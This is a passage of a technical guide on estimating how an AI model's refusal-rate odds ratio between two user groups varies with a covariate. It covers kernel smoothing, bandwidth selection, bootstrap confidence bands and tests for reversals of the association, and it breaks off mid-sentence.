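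The term in square brackets is the small-count bias. For the plug-in estimate, ε(x) is zero and the term equals the 0.09 from the worked point. The amendment cancels this bias. The term in h² arises because users near x are not exactly at x, and more data will not remove it if the bandwidth stays fixed. Algebraically, it splits into three effects that an auditor can recognize in a plot.

Smoothing lowers peaks and raises valleys in log OR(x) by h²/2 times the curvature, where h is the bandwidth. If the true log odds ratio peaks at a score of 50 and falls by 0.5 within 20 points on either side, a bandwidth of 8 lowers the peak by about 0.08 and a bandwidth of 16 lowers it by about 0.32.

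An uneven spread of users shifts the curve sideways, which García-Portugués calls *design bias*. Suppose the number of users halves with every 20 points. The window around 70 then contains more users below 70 than above it, so with h = 8 the estimate effectively describes a score of about 67.8. The shift doesn't change the estimate where the curve is flat.

The remaining effect can create an association where none exists. When group and failure are unrelated at every score, the whole term in h² reduces to

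h²κ₂ × (slope of the logit of group B's share) × (slope of the logit of the failure rate)

The logit of a proportion is the logarithm of its odds. Suppose group B's share falls from 80% at a score of 30 to 20% at a score of 70, while the refusal rate for both groups falls from 4% to 1%. The average slopes of the two logits are −0.069 and −0.035 per point. With h = 8, the bias in the log odds ratio is 0.16, so a true odds ratio of 1 appears as 1.17. Doubling the bandwidth quadruples the bias to 0.63, and the odds ratio appears as nearly 1.9. The formula overstates the bias at so wide a bandwidth, but calculating the weighted averages directly still gives an odds ratio of about 1.65.

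This bias comes from the same confounding that wide bands leave, but within a kernel window. Around a score of 50, the less fluent users in the window are mostly from group B and get more refusals, while the more fluent users are mostly from group A and get fewer. The bias vanishes if either group B's share or the refusal rate has zero slope in fluency. An auditor can't control how refusals vary with fluency but can recruit the groups in the same proportion at every score, which leaves the true OR(x) unchanged. Sending each request under both group labels also keeps the proportion constant. With logged data, the auditor should plot group B's share against x and distrust a gap that appears only where that share and the failure rate both change steeply.

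Hui and Geenens also tried a third estimator, whose ε(x) cancels the term in h² as well. It requires estimates of slopes and curvatures, which are noisy, and it sometimes subtracts so much that the estimated odds ratio becomes negative. It is especially unsuitable for an audit in which the groups are equally large and fare equally well, because the formula for its ε(x) divides by Σ ± 1/pᵢⱼ(x), which is then zero.

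### Choosing the bandwidth

A wider window uses more failures, so the estimate varies less between samples, but its bias grows. With n users and bandwidth h, the variance is proportional to 1/(nh) and the squared bias to h⁴. The bandwidth that minimizes their sum is proportional to n^(−1/5), so it halves when the number of users grows by a factor of 32.

Hui and Geenens use a bandwidth narrower than the optimal one, a practice known as *undersmoothing*. At the optimal bandwidth, the bias and the standard error shrink at the same rate as the sample grows, so the bias shifts a confidence interval centred on the estimate by about the same fraction of its width however large the sample is. They multiply the optimal bandwidth by n^(−1/20), which makes it proportional to n^(−1/4). For 2,000 users the factor is 0.68, so a bandwidth of 11.7 points would become 8, reducing the bias by about half and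 m(x) from 829 to 567. But the ratio of bias to standard error shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many users. The bias may therefore not be negligible in an audit, even with undersmoothing.

The best bandwidth depends on the curvature of the curve that the auditor is trying to estimate. A *direct plug-in* selector estimates the curvature first and inserts it into the formula for the best bandwidth. The standard version, which García-Portugués describes, splits the data into blocks along x, fits a fourth-degree polynomial in each, and refines the result with further kernel estimates. It converges to the best bandwidth much faster than cross-validation does. But its usual implementation, the R function dpill, is designed for local linear estimates, so its formula leaves out the design bias. It also does badly on nearly flat curves, where the ideal bandwidth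 is very wide, because random variation looks like curvature and makes the selected bandwidth too narrow.

*Cross-validation* scores each candidate bandwidth by its prediction error. For each user, it estimates the cell probabilities at that user's x from everyone else's data and measures the squared error against the user's actual cell. If the user's own data were included, a bandwidth near zero would score best, because each estimate would come from that user alone. García-Portugués gives a shortcut that avoids repeating the smoothing n times: the leave-one-out error for user k equals the ordinary error divided by 1 − Wₖ, where Wₖ is the user's own share of the total weight at Xₖ.

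Cross-validation needs adapting for an audit of rare failures. At the worked point, the two refusal cells account for only 3% of the total variance across the four cells, so if the auditor sums the errors over all four, the chosen bandwidth will mainly suit the way group membership changes with x. Scoring only the two failure cells is a reasonable remedy, though Hui and Geenens did not test it. If users sent several requests each, the auditor should leave out all of a user's responses at once. Otherwise, near-copies of the omitted response remain in the data and favour a bandwidth that is too narrow.

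The cross-validation score can have several local minima, so García-Portugués recommends plotting it and searching a full grid of bandwidths. With around 30 refusals in a sample of 2,000, the plot may be almost level over a wide range. No selector can then reliably identify the right bandwidth, so it is better to show the curve at half and twice the chosen bandwidth too. A reversal that appears at only one of the three bandwidths is weak evidence of a real one.

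A single bandwidth also gives very different local sample sizes if users cluster at certain scores. García-Portugués describes variable bandwidths, based on the distance to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, which are wider where there are fewer users. These would keep m(x) more even across the range of scores. The auditor would still have to use the same bandwidth for all four cells at each x, and the bias would vary along the curve with the bandwidth.

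### The ends of the range

At the lowest score in the sample, all the neighbours have higher scores. In the worked example, the estimate at a score of 0 would rely on users whose weighted average score is 6.4, and m(0) would be 284, half its value in the middle. If the true log odds ratio rose by 0.02 per point, the estimate would be too high by about 0.13 for this reason alone. Chen notes that the bias of a density estimate at such an edge is proportional to h instead of h², so narrowing the bandwidth helps less there than elsewhere. The same holds for these cell probabilities.

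Hui and Geenens's theory covers only points at least one bandwidth from either end, and assumes a kernel that gives no weight beyond that distance. The Gaussian kernel also gives weight to users further away. When h = 8, the average score of the users in the window is 2.3 points off centre at one bandwidth from the end and 0.4 points off at two. Omitting two bandwidths at each end is therefore safer, and in this example leaves a curve from 16 to 84. An auditor who needs results for the least fluent users has to recruit even less fluent people, if the test can tell them apart.

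### How the estimators compare in simulations

Hui and Geenens compared their three estimators with two established methods on simulated data, where the true curve is known. One was logistic regression with an interaction term, which makes log OR(x) a straight line. The other was a *generalized additive model* (GAM), which replaces the straight lines of logistic regression with a smooth curve for each group.

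They drew x evenly from −2 to 2 and used three true curves. According to their formulas, log OR(x) in Model A falls gently from about 1.4 to 0.5 over the range they evaluated. In Model B it dips to about 0.5 and then climbs to 3.7. In Model C the association reverses direction as log OR(x) rises from −2.2 to 2.2, with most of the change close to x = 0. For each model they generated 4,000 data sets of 50, 100, 250 and 1,000 people. The kernel estimators used a Gaussian kernel and an undersmoothed direct plug-in bandwidth.

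They calculated the absolute bias and the mean squared error of log OR(x) at 71 points between −1.75 and 1.75, a range that excludes the edges. The tables below give averages over those points for two of the four sample sizes, starting with the bias.

| Model, sample size | Plug-in | Amended | Third estimator | Logistic | GAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 100 | 0.132 | 0.014 | 0.027 | 0.065 | 0.096 |
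| A, 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.040 | 0.011 |
| B, 100 | 0.316 | 0.056 | 0.046 | 0.364 | 0.218 |
| B, 1,000 | 0.034 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.354 | 0.053 |
| C, 100 | 0.291 | 0.113 | 0.100 | 0.608 | 0.415 |
| C, 1,000 | 0.076 | 0.066 | 0.061 | 0.607 | 0.163 |

The mean squared error combines the bias with the variation between samples, so it is a better guide than the bias alone to how far off a single audit would be.

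| Model, sample size | Plug-in | Amended | Third estimator | Logistic | GAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 100 | 1.106 | 0.730 | 0.792 | 0.344 | 0.646 |
| A, 1,000 | 0.077 | 0.075 | 0.079 | 0.042 | 0.045 |
| B, 100 | 2.429 | 0.748 | 0.809 | 0.851 | 1.116 |
| B, 1,000 | 0.096 | 0.053 | 0.057 | 0.192 | 0.058 |
| C, 100 | 2.062 | 0.828 | 0.953 | 0.963 | 1.263 |
| C, 1,000 | 0.132 | 0.079 | 0.130 | 0.534 | 0.246 |

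The amendment lowered the mean squared error in every configuration, most of all in small samples. For Model B with 50 people, the error fell from 17.5 with the plug-in estimator to 1.2 with the amended one. The third estimator often had slightly less bias than the amended one but always had a larger mean squared error. It also produced negative odds ratios, including 105 negative estimates for Model C even with 1,000 people per data set. Hui and Geenens recommend the amended estimator, and their results give no reason to prefer another kernel version.

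Logistic regression had the lowest mean squared error at every sample size for Model A, whose true curve is nearly straight. But its bias for Models B and C hardly changed between 100 and 1,000 people, because it fits a straight line regardless of the sample size.

Hui and Geenens attributed the kernel estimator's poor performance on Model A to the bandwidth. They reanalysed the same data sets using cross-validation, which chose bandwidths about five times as wide on average. The estimator's mean squared error fell from 0.730 to 0.243 with 100 people and from 0.075 to 0.038 with 1,000. Its error was then lower than that of logistic regression or the GAM at all four sample sizes, though only slightly lower than that of logistic regression at 1,000 people (0.038 against 0.042). They reran only Model A this way, so it is unclear whether cross-validation would also do well on a sharp reversal.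 They call for a thorough comparison of bandwidth selectors.

The experiments by Guo and colleagues offer slight further support for kernel smoothing. On both data sets, estimating OR(x) by kernel smoothing reduced the variance of their estimated treatment effect more than logistic regression did. It also reduced the variance more than a neural network did on the one data set where they tried all three. But they used only an average of the log odds ratio, so their results are little evidence of how accurate the curve is at any one covariate value.

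For an audit of refusals, the rows for 100 people are probably more relevant than those for 1,000. Groups and outcomes in the simulations split roughly evenly, which makes the variance of the log odds ratio about 16/m(x). With refusal rates of 1% and 2% in the two groups, it is about 304/m(x), or 19 times as large. By this rough measure, 2,000 users in a refusal audit provide as much information as 105 people in the simulation. With 100 people, the amended estimator had a typical error of 0.91 on Model C, enough to make an odds ratio two and a half times too high or too low. Logistic regression, which assumes the wrong shape for the curve, was only slightly worse. With 1,000 people, its mean squared error was almost seven times that of the amended estimator. The kernel estimator's flexibility therefore helps mainly in audits with many failures, such as audits of errors on hard questions,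 or with very large samples.

### The steps in order

The pseudocode below uses a Gaussian kernel and one request per user. BF and BS stand for failures and successes in group B, and AF and AS for those in group A. The common bandwidth, the amended estimator and the factor n^(−1/20) come from Hui and Geenens, who applied the factor to direct plug-in bandwidths. To adapt the method for an audit, the pseudocode applies the factor to a cross-validated bandwidth, scores only the two failure cells, omits two bandwidths at each end, and reports m(x) and the curves at h/2 and 2h.

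```
INPUT: covariate X[k] and cell[k] (BF, BS, AF or AS) for users k = 1 to n
       a list of candidate bandwidths, fixed in advance

weight(x, k, h) = exp( -((x - X[k]) / h)^2 / 2 )

# Choose one bandwidth for all four cells
for each candidate h:
    score[h] = 0
    for each user k:
        for each cell c in {BF, AF}:
            p = share of the total weight at X[k] that falls in cell c,
                leaving out user k
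            z = 1 if cell[k] is c, otherwise 0
            score[h] = score[h] + (z - p)^2
plot score against h
h = (candidate with the lowest score) * n^(-1/20)

# Estimate the curve
for each x from min(X) + 2h to max(X) - 2h:
    for each cell c:
        count[c] = sqrt(2) * (sum of weight(x, k, h) over users k in cell c)
    m(x) = count[BF] + count[BS] + count[AF] + count[AS]
    logOR(x) = log( (count[BF] + 0.5) * (count[AS] + 0.5)
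                  / ((count[BS] + 0.5) * (count[AF] + 0.5)) )

OUTPUT: logOR(x), m(x) and the four local counts at each x
        the same curve at h/2 and 2h
```

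## Confidence intervals and bands by bootstrap

At the worked example's test score of 50, the amended log odds ratio of 0.63 rested on fewer than nine refusals, so the auditor needs to know how far it could be from the true value. Hui and Geenens give two intervals for a single value of x, one from a formula and one from a bootstrap. They do not give a band for the whole curve, which has to be wider than these intervals, but their bootstrap can be extended to produce one.

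### The large-sample interval

The formula comes from the *delta method*, which approximates the variance of a logarithm from the variance of the quantity inside it. The 95% interval for log OR(x) is

amended estimate ± 1.96 × √{ [ν₀/(nhf(x))] × Σ 1/[p̂ᵢⱼ(x) + ε(x)] }

with the sum over the four cells. Since m(x) = nhf(x)/ν₀ and ε(x) = 1/(2m(x)), the expression under the root simplifies to

SE² = Σ 1/(cᵢⱼ + ½)

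where cᵢⱼ = m(x)p̂ᵢⱼ(x) is the local count in each cell. This is the standard error of an ordinary two-by-two table with one half added to each cell. It is a slight shortcut, because Hui and Geenens put the amended probabilities into the formula for the plug-in estimate. Applying the delta method to the amended estimator itself gave them a very complex expression.

At the worked point, with 2,000 users and refusal rates of 2% and 1%,

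SE² = 1/6.17 + 1/278.4 + 1/3.34 + 1/281.3 = 0.469

so the standard error is 0.68. The interval for the log odds ratio runs from −0.72 to 1.97, and for the odds ratio from 0.49 to 7.2. The true odds of refusal in group B could be half those in group A or seven times as high. The two refusal cells account for 98% of the squared standard error. Without the added halves, the interval would run from 0.48 to 8.5.

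### The multinomial-1 bootstrap

The formula assumes that the estimate varies symmetrically around the truth, which is doubtful when a cell contains about three refusals. It also ignores the bias from smoothing. Hui and Geenens's bootstrap makes some allowance for both:

1. Estimate the four cell probabilities at each user's covariate value, using a *pilot bandwidth* g that is wider than h.
2. Keep each user's covariate value, but draw a new cell for the user with those probabilities. At the worked point, a user who scored 50 would become a refused member of group B with probability 0.01, an answered member of B with probability 0.49, a refused member of A with probability 0.005 and an answered member of A with probability 0.495.
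3. Calculate the amended log odds ratio at x from the new cells, using the original bandwidth h.
4. Subtract the log odds ratio of the pilot curve at x.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 500 times, and find the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences, l and u.

The 95% interval runs from the original estimate minus u to the original estimate minus l. The upper percentile sets the lower limit because the pilot curve stands in for the true curve. If the recalculated estimates often overshoot the pilot curve, the original estimate has probably overshot the true curve, and the interval should extend further down.

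The name refers to step 2, which makes one draw per user from a multinomial distribution, the extension of a coin toss to several outcomes. Because the draw can move a user from one group to the other, it suits a sample in which group membership was random, such as a random selection from logs. If the auditor recruited fixed numbers from each group, keeping each user's group and redrawing only whether the model failed would be more natural, but Hui and Geenens did not test that version.

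The pilot bandwidth is wider than h because smoothing bias depends on the slopes and curvature of the cell probabilities. A curve estimated with h has many small random wiggles that make its curvature unreliable, and a wider bandwidth removes most of them. Smoothing the redrawn data with h then gives an estimate that differs from the pilot curve by about as much as the original estimate differs from the true curve, and subtracting the percentiles corrects for this difference.

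The pilot bandwidth g should shrink in proportion to n^(−1/9), compared with n^(−1/4) for h. Hui and Geenens do not specify the constant. In the worked example, where the optimal bandwidth was 11.7 points and h was 8, scaling the optimal bandwidth in the same way makes g about 23. Their theory covers only points at least g from either end, so the interval is less trustworthy for scores below 23 or above 77, even though the curve extends from 16 to 84.

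For simplicity, they add the same ε(x) to the pilot curve as to the estimate, though they remark that an amount based on g would be more natural. This choice matters slightly more in a refusal audit than in their simulations. It pulls the pilot value towards zero and at the worked point would shift the whole interval down by roughly 0.08, about a ninth of a standard error. An amount based on g would reduce the shift to about 0.03.

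### How often the intervals contain the truth

Hui and Geenens tested the intervals on the three curves from their earlier simulations, at x = −1, 0 and 1.5. They generated 1,000 data sets of each size and used 500 resamples per interval, because they had found that 1,000 gave similar intervals. The table shows the range of results across the three curves, with widths on the log scale.

| People, point | Large-sample coverage | Mean width | Bootstrap coverage | Mean width |
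|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, x = −1 | 96.9–97.6% | 4.65–5.20 | 92.4–94.4% | 4.18–4.47 |
| 50, x = 0 | 97.8–98.8% | 4.64–4.77 | 94.2–95.0% | 4.23–4.45 |
| 50, x = 1.5 | 93.2–98.2% | 4.84–5.89 | 92.2–92.6% | 4.27–4.80 |
| 100, x = 0 | 95.6–97.4% | 3.31–3.38 | 95.0–95.6% | 3.28–3.34 |
| 100, x = 1.5 | 95.2–98.0% | 3.56–4.51 | 93.8–96.4% | 3.46–3.76 |
| 250, x = −1 | 94.2–95.4% | 2.04–2.44 | 94.4–95.2% | 2.01–2.35 |
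| 250, x = 0 | 95.2–97.2% | 2.10–2.11 | 94.8–95.4% | 2.09–2.10 |
| 250, x = 1.5 | 95.2–95.8% | 2.11–2.82 | 94.2–95.2% | 2.10–2.69 |

With 1,000 data sets, a method whose true coverage is 95% will usually show coverage between 93.6% and 96.4%. In the table, the bootstrap falls below this range only with 50 people, by which point its coverage is two to three points too low for two of the three curves at x = −1 and all three at x = 1.5. The large-sample interval tends to cover too often in small samples. Hui and Geenens prefer the bootstrap because its intervals are usually narrower, but at 250 people the two hardly differ. For a single point on the curve, a cautious auditor can reasonably use the large-sample formula. The plug-in estimate without the added halves gave much wider intervals in small samples, with a mean width of up to 9.34 at 50 people.

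An interval can have good coverage and still be too wide to be informative. With 250 people, the mean widths are 2.0 to 2.8 on the log scale, so the upper limit for the odds ratio is typically 7 to 17 times the lower one.

The simulations also had no rare cells. At x = 0, the widths imply roughly 2, 5 and 13 local observations in every cell at the three sample sizes. The worked point has 3 refusals in one group and 6 in the other, beside nearly 300 answered requests in each. This table is much more lopsided than any that Hui and Geenens tried, and their proofs assume cell probabilities that stay well away from zero.

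The bootstrap probably understated the uncertainty in Hui and Geenens's analysis of 200 intensive-care patients, because only two of them died after an elective admission, which left one cell nearly empty. The bootstrap intervals for the odds ratio between emergency and elective admissions run from 0.20 to 4.0 at age 30, from 5.0 to 64 at age 50 and from 1.3 to 22 at age 70. Hui and Geenens conclude that admission type matters for older patients but that there is no strong evidence it does for younger ones. But the interval at age 50 is 2.55 wide on the log scale, narrower than the 2.92 for the odds ratio from all 200 patients, even though an estimate that relies mainly on patients near 50 should be less precise than one that uses everybody.

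### From intervals to a band

All of these are *pointwise intervals*, each with 95% coverage at one x chosen in advance. An auditor who looks along the curve for places where the interval excludes 1 has many chances to find one by luck. Suppose the true odds ratio is 1 everywhere and the curve spans seven roughly independent windows, about the length of the curve from 16 to 84 in the worked example. The chance that at least one interval excludes 1 is then 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%. *Regression analysis of mixed sparse synchronous and asynchronous longitudinal covariates* (2023) found the same problem in simulations of kernel-weighted regression curves. Pointwise intervals covered whole curves less often than they should, while coverage of a bootstrap band approached the intended rate as the sample grew.

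A *simultaneous band* covers the whole curve with the stated probability. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) describes the usual kind as a set of pointwise intervals, all widened by the same factor. The simplest way to choose the factor is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of points examined. For the 69 whole-number scores from 16 to 84, each interval then extends 3.38 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. This band is wider than necessary because neighbouring estimates share most of their data and tend to be wrong together.

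The bootstrap can give a smaller factor if we record the largest deviation of each resampled curve. *Learning the Average Dose-Response Function with a Right-Censored Treatment* (2026) does this for a kernel estimate of how an outcome depends on a dose, but it multiplies each person's contribution by a random number instead of redrawing outcomes. The pseudocode below uses the largest deviations with the multinomial-1 bootstrap.

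```
INPUT: covariate X[k] and cell[k] for users k = 1 to n
       bandwidth h, wider pilot bandwidth g, a fine grid of x values
       logOR(x), the amended estimate with bandwidth h

for each user k:
    prob[k] = the four cell probabilities at X[k], using bandwidth g
pilot(x) = the amended log odds ratio at x, using bandwidth g

for b = 1 to 1000:
    draw a new cell for every user k with probabilities prob[k]
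    for each x on the grid:
        D[b, x] = (amended log odds ratio from the new cells,
                   using bandwidth h) - pilot(x)

for each x:  s(x) = standard deviation of D[b, x] over all b
for each b:  T[b] = largest value of |D[b, x]| / s(x) on the grid
c = 95th percentile of T

OUTPUT: the band from logOR(x) - c * s(x) to logOR(x) + c * s(x)
```

Dividing by s(x) stops the sparsest part of the range from determining c for the rest. For the worked example, Rice's formula, which approximates how often a smooth random curve crosses a given level, gives a c of about 2.75. At a score of 50, the band would then run from 0.28 to 12, compared with 0.49 to 7.2 for the pointwise interval. With so few refusals, the bootstrap value of c could differ noticeably from this approximation. If a valid band excludes 1 at some score, the auditor can report a gap there without further correction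 for having checked many scores.

The grid has to be fine compared with the bandwidth, or it will miss the points where the estimate deviates most and make c too small. Imai (2025), in *Accuracy of Uniform Inference on Fine Grid Points*, measured this effect for kernel density estimates. In one design with 5,000 observations, a grid of 15 points reduced the coverage of a 95% band by 11.9 percentage points, while a grid of 100 points reduced it by only 0.6. For a given grid, the problem was generally worse in larger samples, because the bandwidth shrinks as the sample grows. In the worked example, a grid step of one score is an eighth of the bandwidth, which should be fine enough.

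No published study appears to have tested this band, or any other bootstrap band, on kernel-smoothed odds ratios. Before using it, an auditor should simulate data from a chosen odds ratio curve, with the audit's sample size, group shares and failure rates, and check how often the band covers that curve.

### Smoothing bias

An interval built from the standard error alone is centred in the wrong place if the estimate is biased. Hall and Horowitz (2013), in *A simple bootstrap method for constructing nonparametric confidence bands for functions*, give the coverage of a nominal 95% interval in large samples as

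Φ(1.96 + b) − Φ(−1.96 + b)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and b is the bias divided by the standard error. Coverage is 95% only when b is zero. A bias half the size of the standard error reduces it to 92%, and a bias equal to the standard error reduces it to 83%.

In a small refusal audit, bias matters less than sampling error. In the previous section's example, confounding within the kernel window produced a bias of 0.16. With a standard error of 0.68, that bias lowers coverage only to about 94%. But if the auditor collected 25 times as many users and kept the same bandwidth, the standard error would fall to 0.15 and coverage to about 80%. A large audit can therefore report a narrow interval around a gap that smoothing created.

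One option is to leave the bias uncorrected and disclose it. As Chen shows for density estimates, the interval then has the right coverage for the estimator's expected value, which is a smoothed version of the true curve. Some textbooks call the result a "variability band". However, a regulator who wants to know about 70-year-olds may not be satisfied with a weighted average of people around 70.

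The usual remedy for bias is undersmoothing, which Hui and Geenens use. It makes the intervals wider and the curve more wiggly. Hall and Horowitz also point out that there is no widely used method for deciding how much to undersmooth. The alternative is to estimate the bias, generally with a wider bandwidth, and subtract it. That requires estimates of curvature, which are noisy. The multinomial-1 bootstrap combines the two approaches, since h is narrower than optimal and g is wider.

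Hall and Horowitz's own method needs only an ordinary bandwidth. It builds uncorrected intervals, uses a bootstrap to estimate how often they would cover the curve at each x, and finds the nominal level needed for 95% coverage there. That level might be 97% at some points and 99% at others. These levels are too erratic to use individually, so the method applies a single level that is high enough for, say, 90% of the x values. The remaining 10% usually lie near peaks and troughs, where smoothing bias is greatest. This is a problem for an auditor because the gap looks worst at the peak of the curve.

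The method was tested on continuous outcomes with normally distributed noise and compared with undersmoothing. The table gives the share of x values with at least 95% coverage for samples of 100.

| True curve | Noise | Hall and Horowitz | Undersmoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp peak | High | 77% | 80% |
| Trough and peak | High | 81% | 84% |
| Gentle rise and fall | High | 99.5% | 100% |
| Sharp peak | Low | 83% | 80% |
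| Trough and peak | Low | 95% | 82% |
| Gentle rise and fall | Low | 100% | 98% |

Their method did better than undersmoothing when the noise was low and slightly worse when it was high. Undersmoothing had an advantage in this comparison because they gave it the bandwidth that worked best for each curve, which nobody would know in practice. Still, an audit of rare failures is closer to the noisy case, so these results give little reason to abandon undersmoothing there.

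Their intervals are also pointwise. Horowitz and Krishnamurthy (2017), in *A bootstrap method for constructing pointwise and uniform confidence bands*, extend the method to simultaneous bands by allowing for the largest and smallest estimated bias anywhere on the curve. They do this for medians and other quantiles and say the same could be done for averages, but do not try it.

A fourth approach corrects the bias and uses the bootstrap to measure the noise that the correction adds. Chen (2017), in *Nonparametric Inference via Bootstrapping the Debiased Estimator*, subtracts an estimate of the curvature term from a local linear estimate, using the same bandwidth for both. The curvature estimate is too noisy to be accurate by itself, but the band is still valid with an ordinary cross-validated bandwidth as long as each resample repeats the correction and so reproduces the noise. In Chen's simulation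 with 500 observations of a sine curve, bootstrap coverage was close to the intended level for the debiased estimator but poor for the usual one.

Debiasing works less well for an odds ratio. Chen notes that the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, which the odds-ratio curve uses, is more complicated to debias because of its design bias. The correction can also push an estimated probability below zero, which is likely when a refusal rate is 1%. Hui and Geenens's third estimator failed in a similar way. Debiasing is therefore more promising for audits of common errors, though even there someone would first have to test it on the odds ratio.

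### Bands for binary outcomes

Most recent work on simultaneous bands concerns continuous outcomes. For example, *Simultaneous inference for additive regression* (2026) simulates outcomes as a smooth function plus random error and builds its bands over the middle 80% of the range to avoid the edges.

Aronow and Lopatto (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Sets for Binary Regression without Design Smoothness*, study binary outcomes and seek a confidence set that is *honest*, meaning that its coverage holds uniformly over a class of curves as the sample grows. Without that property, coverage may be poor for some curve at every sample size. A set wide enough for the roughest curve in the class may be too wide to be useful, while a set suited to smooth curves can miss a rough one. They prove that an honest set can adjust its size to the unknown smoothness if the possible degrees of smoothness differ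 by at most a factor of two. Over a wider range, they have to exclude some curves that are too hard to tell from smoother ones.

Their sets limit the average squared error over the whole range, so they are not bands. A curve in the set could still be far from the estimate over a few years of age. The sets are also for a single probability rather than a ratio built from four. The same tension still applies to odds ratios, because no method can rule out a reversal much narrower than the bandwidth unless the auditor assumes the curve is smooth.

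The closest existing method to a band for OR(x) replaces kernels with *splines*, curves made of smoothly joined polynomial pieces. In *Estimation and Inference in Generalized Additive Coefficient Models for Nonlinear Interactions* (2015), Ma, Carroll and colleagues construct simultaneous bands for the coefficient of one variable as it changes smoothly with another. That coefficient is log OR(x) if the model is logistic, the outcome is failure and the first variable is group membership. They developed the method to study how the effects of genes on obesity vary with sleep and exercise. In their simulations, a smoothed bootstrap improved coverage over the ordinary bootstrap. An auditor willing to assume that log OR(x) is a straight line can use the simpler large-sample bands for ordinary logistic regression in *Construction of Simultaneous Confidence Bands for Multiple Logistic Regression Models*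 (2016).

### Several responses per user or prompt

The multinomial-1 bootstrap redraws every response independently. If each user sent ten requests, it would treat those requests as coming from ten different users and produce intervals that are too narrow. With a correlation of 0.1 between failures on the same user's requests, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large as for independent requests. If the 2,000 requests in the worked example came from 200 such users, the standard error at a score of 50 would be 0.94 instead of 0.68, and the interval would run from 0.29 to 12.

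The remedy is to resample whole users with the ordinary bootstrap, so that each draw includes all of a user's requests. *A Time-Varying and Covariate-Dependent Correlation Model for Multivariate Longitudinal Studies* (2026) builds simultaneous bands this way for people measured repeatedly over time. *Functional Regression with Interacting Latent Mean and Variance Processes* (2026) also resamples whole subjects, and reports coverage reasonably close to 95% in many, but not all, of its simulations. Neither paper deals with odds ratios.

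When an auditor sends each prompt under both group labels, the bootstrap should resample prompts, keeping each prompt's two responses together. Treating the two responses as independent usually makes the interval too wide, because the model is more likely to refuse a prompt under one label if it refuses it under the other. In the earlier paired example, allowing for the pairing reduces the standard error of the marginal log odds ratio from 0.195 to 0.139 and narrows the interval for the odds ratio from 1.38–2.96 to 1.54–2.65. If the auditor sends the same prompt with several stated ages, all of those responses should stay together too.

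Resampling whole users or prompts changes only one step of the band algorithm. There is no pilot curve to subtract from each resampled estimate, so the algorithm subtracts the original estimate instead. These differences measure the estimate's variability but not its smoothing bias. The auditor therefore has to rely on undersmoothing or describe the result as a band for the smoothed curve.

Some audits have two kinds of cluster, such as users and tasks. If 200 users all attempt the same four tasks, resampling users shows how the results might change with different users but not with different tasks. The band then applies only to those four tasks, however many users are added.

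## Testing whether the association changes or reverses

An estimated curve for OR(x) is never perfectly flat, because the estimate at each x relies on a different mix of users. If the curve rises or crosses 1, an auditor needs to test whether chance alone could have produced that shape.

### Three hypotheses

The auditor can test three hypotheses about the curve:

- *No association*: OR(x) is 1 at every x. Statisticians call this conditional independence.
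- *Constant association*: OR(x) has the same value at every x, whether or not that value is 1.
- *No reversal*: log OR(x) may vary in size, but it is never positive at one x and negative at another.

If the odds ratio is 2 for all users, the association is constant. If the ratio rises from 1.5 to 4 with age or fluency, the association changes but does not reverse, because the ratio stays above 1. Evidence of a reversal is evidence against all three hypotheses (no association, a constant association, and no reversal). However, a small p-value for "no association" does not show that the association changes with age or fluency, let alone that it reverses.

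A simultaneous 95% band for the odds ratio can test whether an association exists, changes or reverses. If the band excludes 1 at some x, there is an association. If no horizontal line fits inside the band, the association is not constant. If the band is entirely above 1 at one x and entirely below 1 at another, the association reverses. These tests have little power in small audits. In the worked example of 2,000 users, the band extends 1.87 on either side of the estimated log odds ratio at a score of 50. If it were equally wide everywhere, the auditor could establish a reversal only if the estimated odds ratio were above 6.5 at one score and below 0.15 at another. An auditor needs less evidence when using a test designed for a single hypothesis.

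### A significant region next to a non-significant one

Suppose an auditor finds a gap among younger users with p = 0.005 and a gap among older users with p = 0.2. These results do not show that the gap affects only younger users. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) uses the same two p-values to explain why. They correspond to estimates 2.81 and 1.28 standard errors from zero. If the standard errors are equal, the estimates differ by 1.53 standard errors, and the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large as each one. The difference is therefore only 1.08 of its own standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.28. *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006) makes the general point.

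Hui and Geenens come close to this mistake when they use their intervals at ages 30, 50 and 70 to check whether the gap is smaller for younger intensive-care patients. Only the interval at 30 includes an odds ratio of 1, but that does not test whether the odds ratios differ between ages. If we treat the intervals as independent and symmetric, the log odds ratios at 30 and 70 differ by 1.8 with a standard error of about 1.05, so z = 1.7. Between 30 and 50, z is about 3.0, but this calculation relies on the interval at 50, which is probably too narrow.

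The paper tests for change only with the interaction term in a logistic regression, which gives p = 0.622. This result isn't decisive because the term can detect only a steady rise or fall. The fitted line slopes down with age, while the kernel estimate is lowest among the young.

The right approach is to test the difference between the log odds ratios directly. In the three-band example with opposite gaps, the log odds ratio is 0.703 in the low band and −0.703 in the high band, each with a standard error of 0.195. The difference is 1.41, with a standard error of √(0.195² + 0.195²) = 0.28, so z = 5.1 and chance is not a plausible explanation. With a tenth of the data, the two refusal counts in each band would be 8 and 4. The difference would still be 1.41, but its standard error would be 0.87 and z only 1.6.

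The usual test of constancy across more than two bands squares the distance of each band's log odds ratio from their weighted mean, divides it by the squared standard error of that log odds ratio, and adds up the results. For the three bands, the sum is 26.0. If the association were constant, the sum would follow a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom and exceed 26.0 in about two samples per million. With the same odds ratios but a tenth of the data, the sum is 2.6 and the p-value is 0.27.

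### Gail and Simon's test for a reversal

Medical researchers face the same problem when a treatment seems to help some patients and harm others. *Testing for Qualitative Interactions between Treatment Effects and Patient Subsets* (Gail and Simon, 1985) distinguishes effects that vary only in size from *qualitative interactions*, where the direction changes. Gail and Simon consider qualitative interactions more important because a doctor would then choose different treatments for different patients.

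Their test needs an estimate θ̂ₖ and a standard error sₖ from each of q separate bands. It adds up (θ̂ₖ/sₖ)² over the bands with positive estimates, does the same for those with negative estimates, and takes the smaller sum as the statistic Q. A large Q requires strong evidence in both directions. The p-value, as SAS's *The FREQ Procedure* gives it, is

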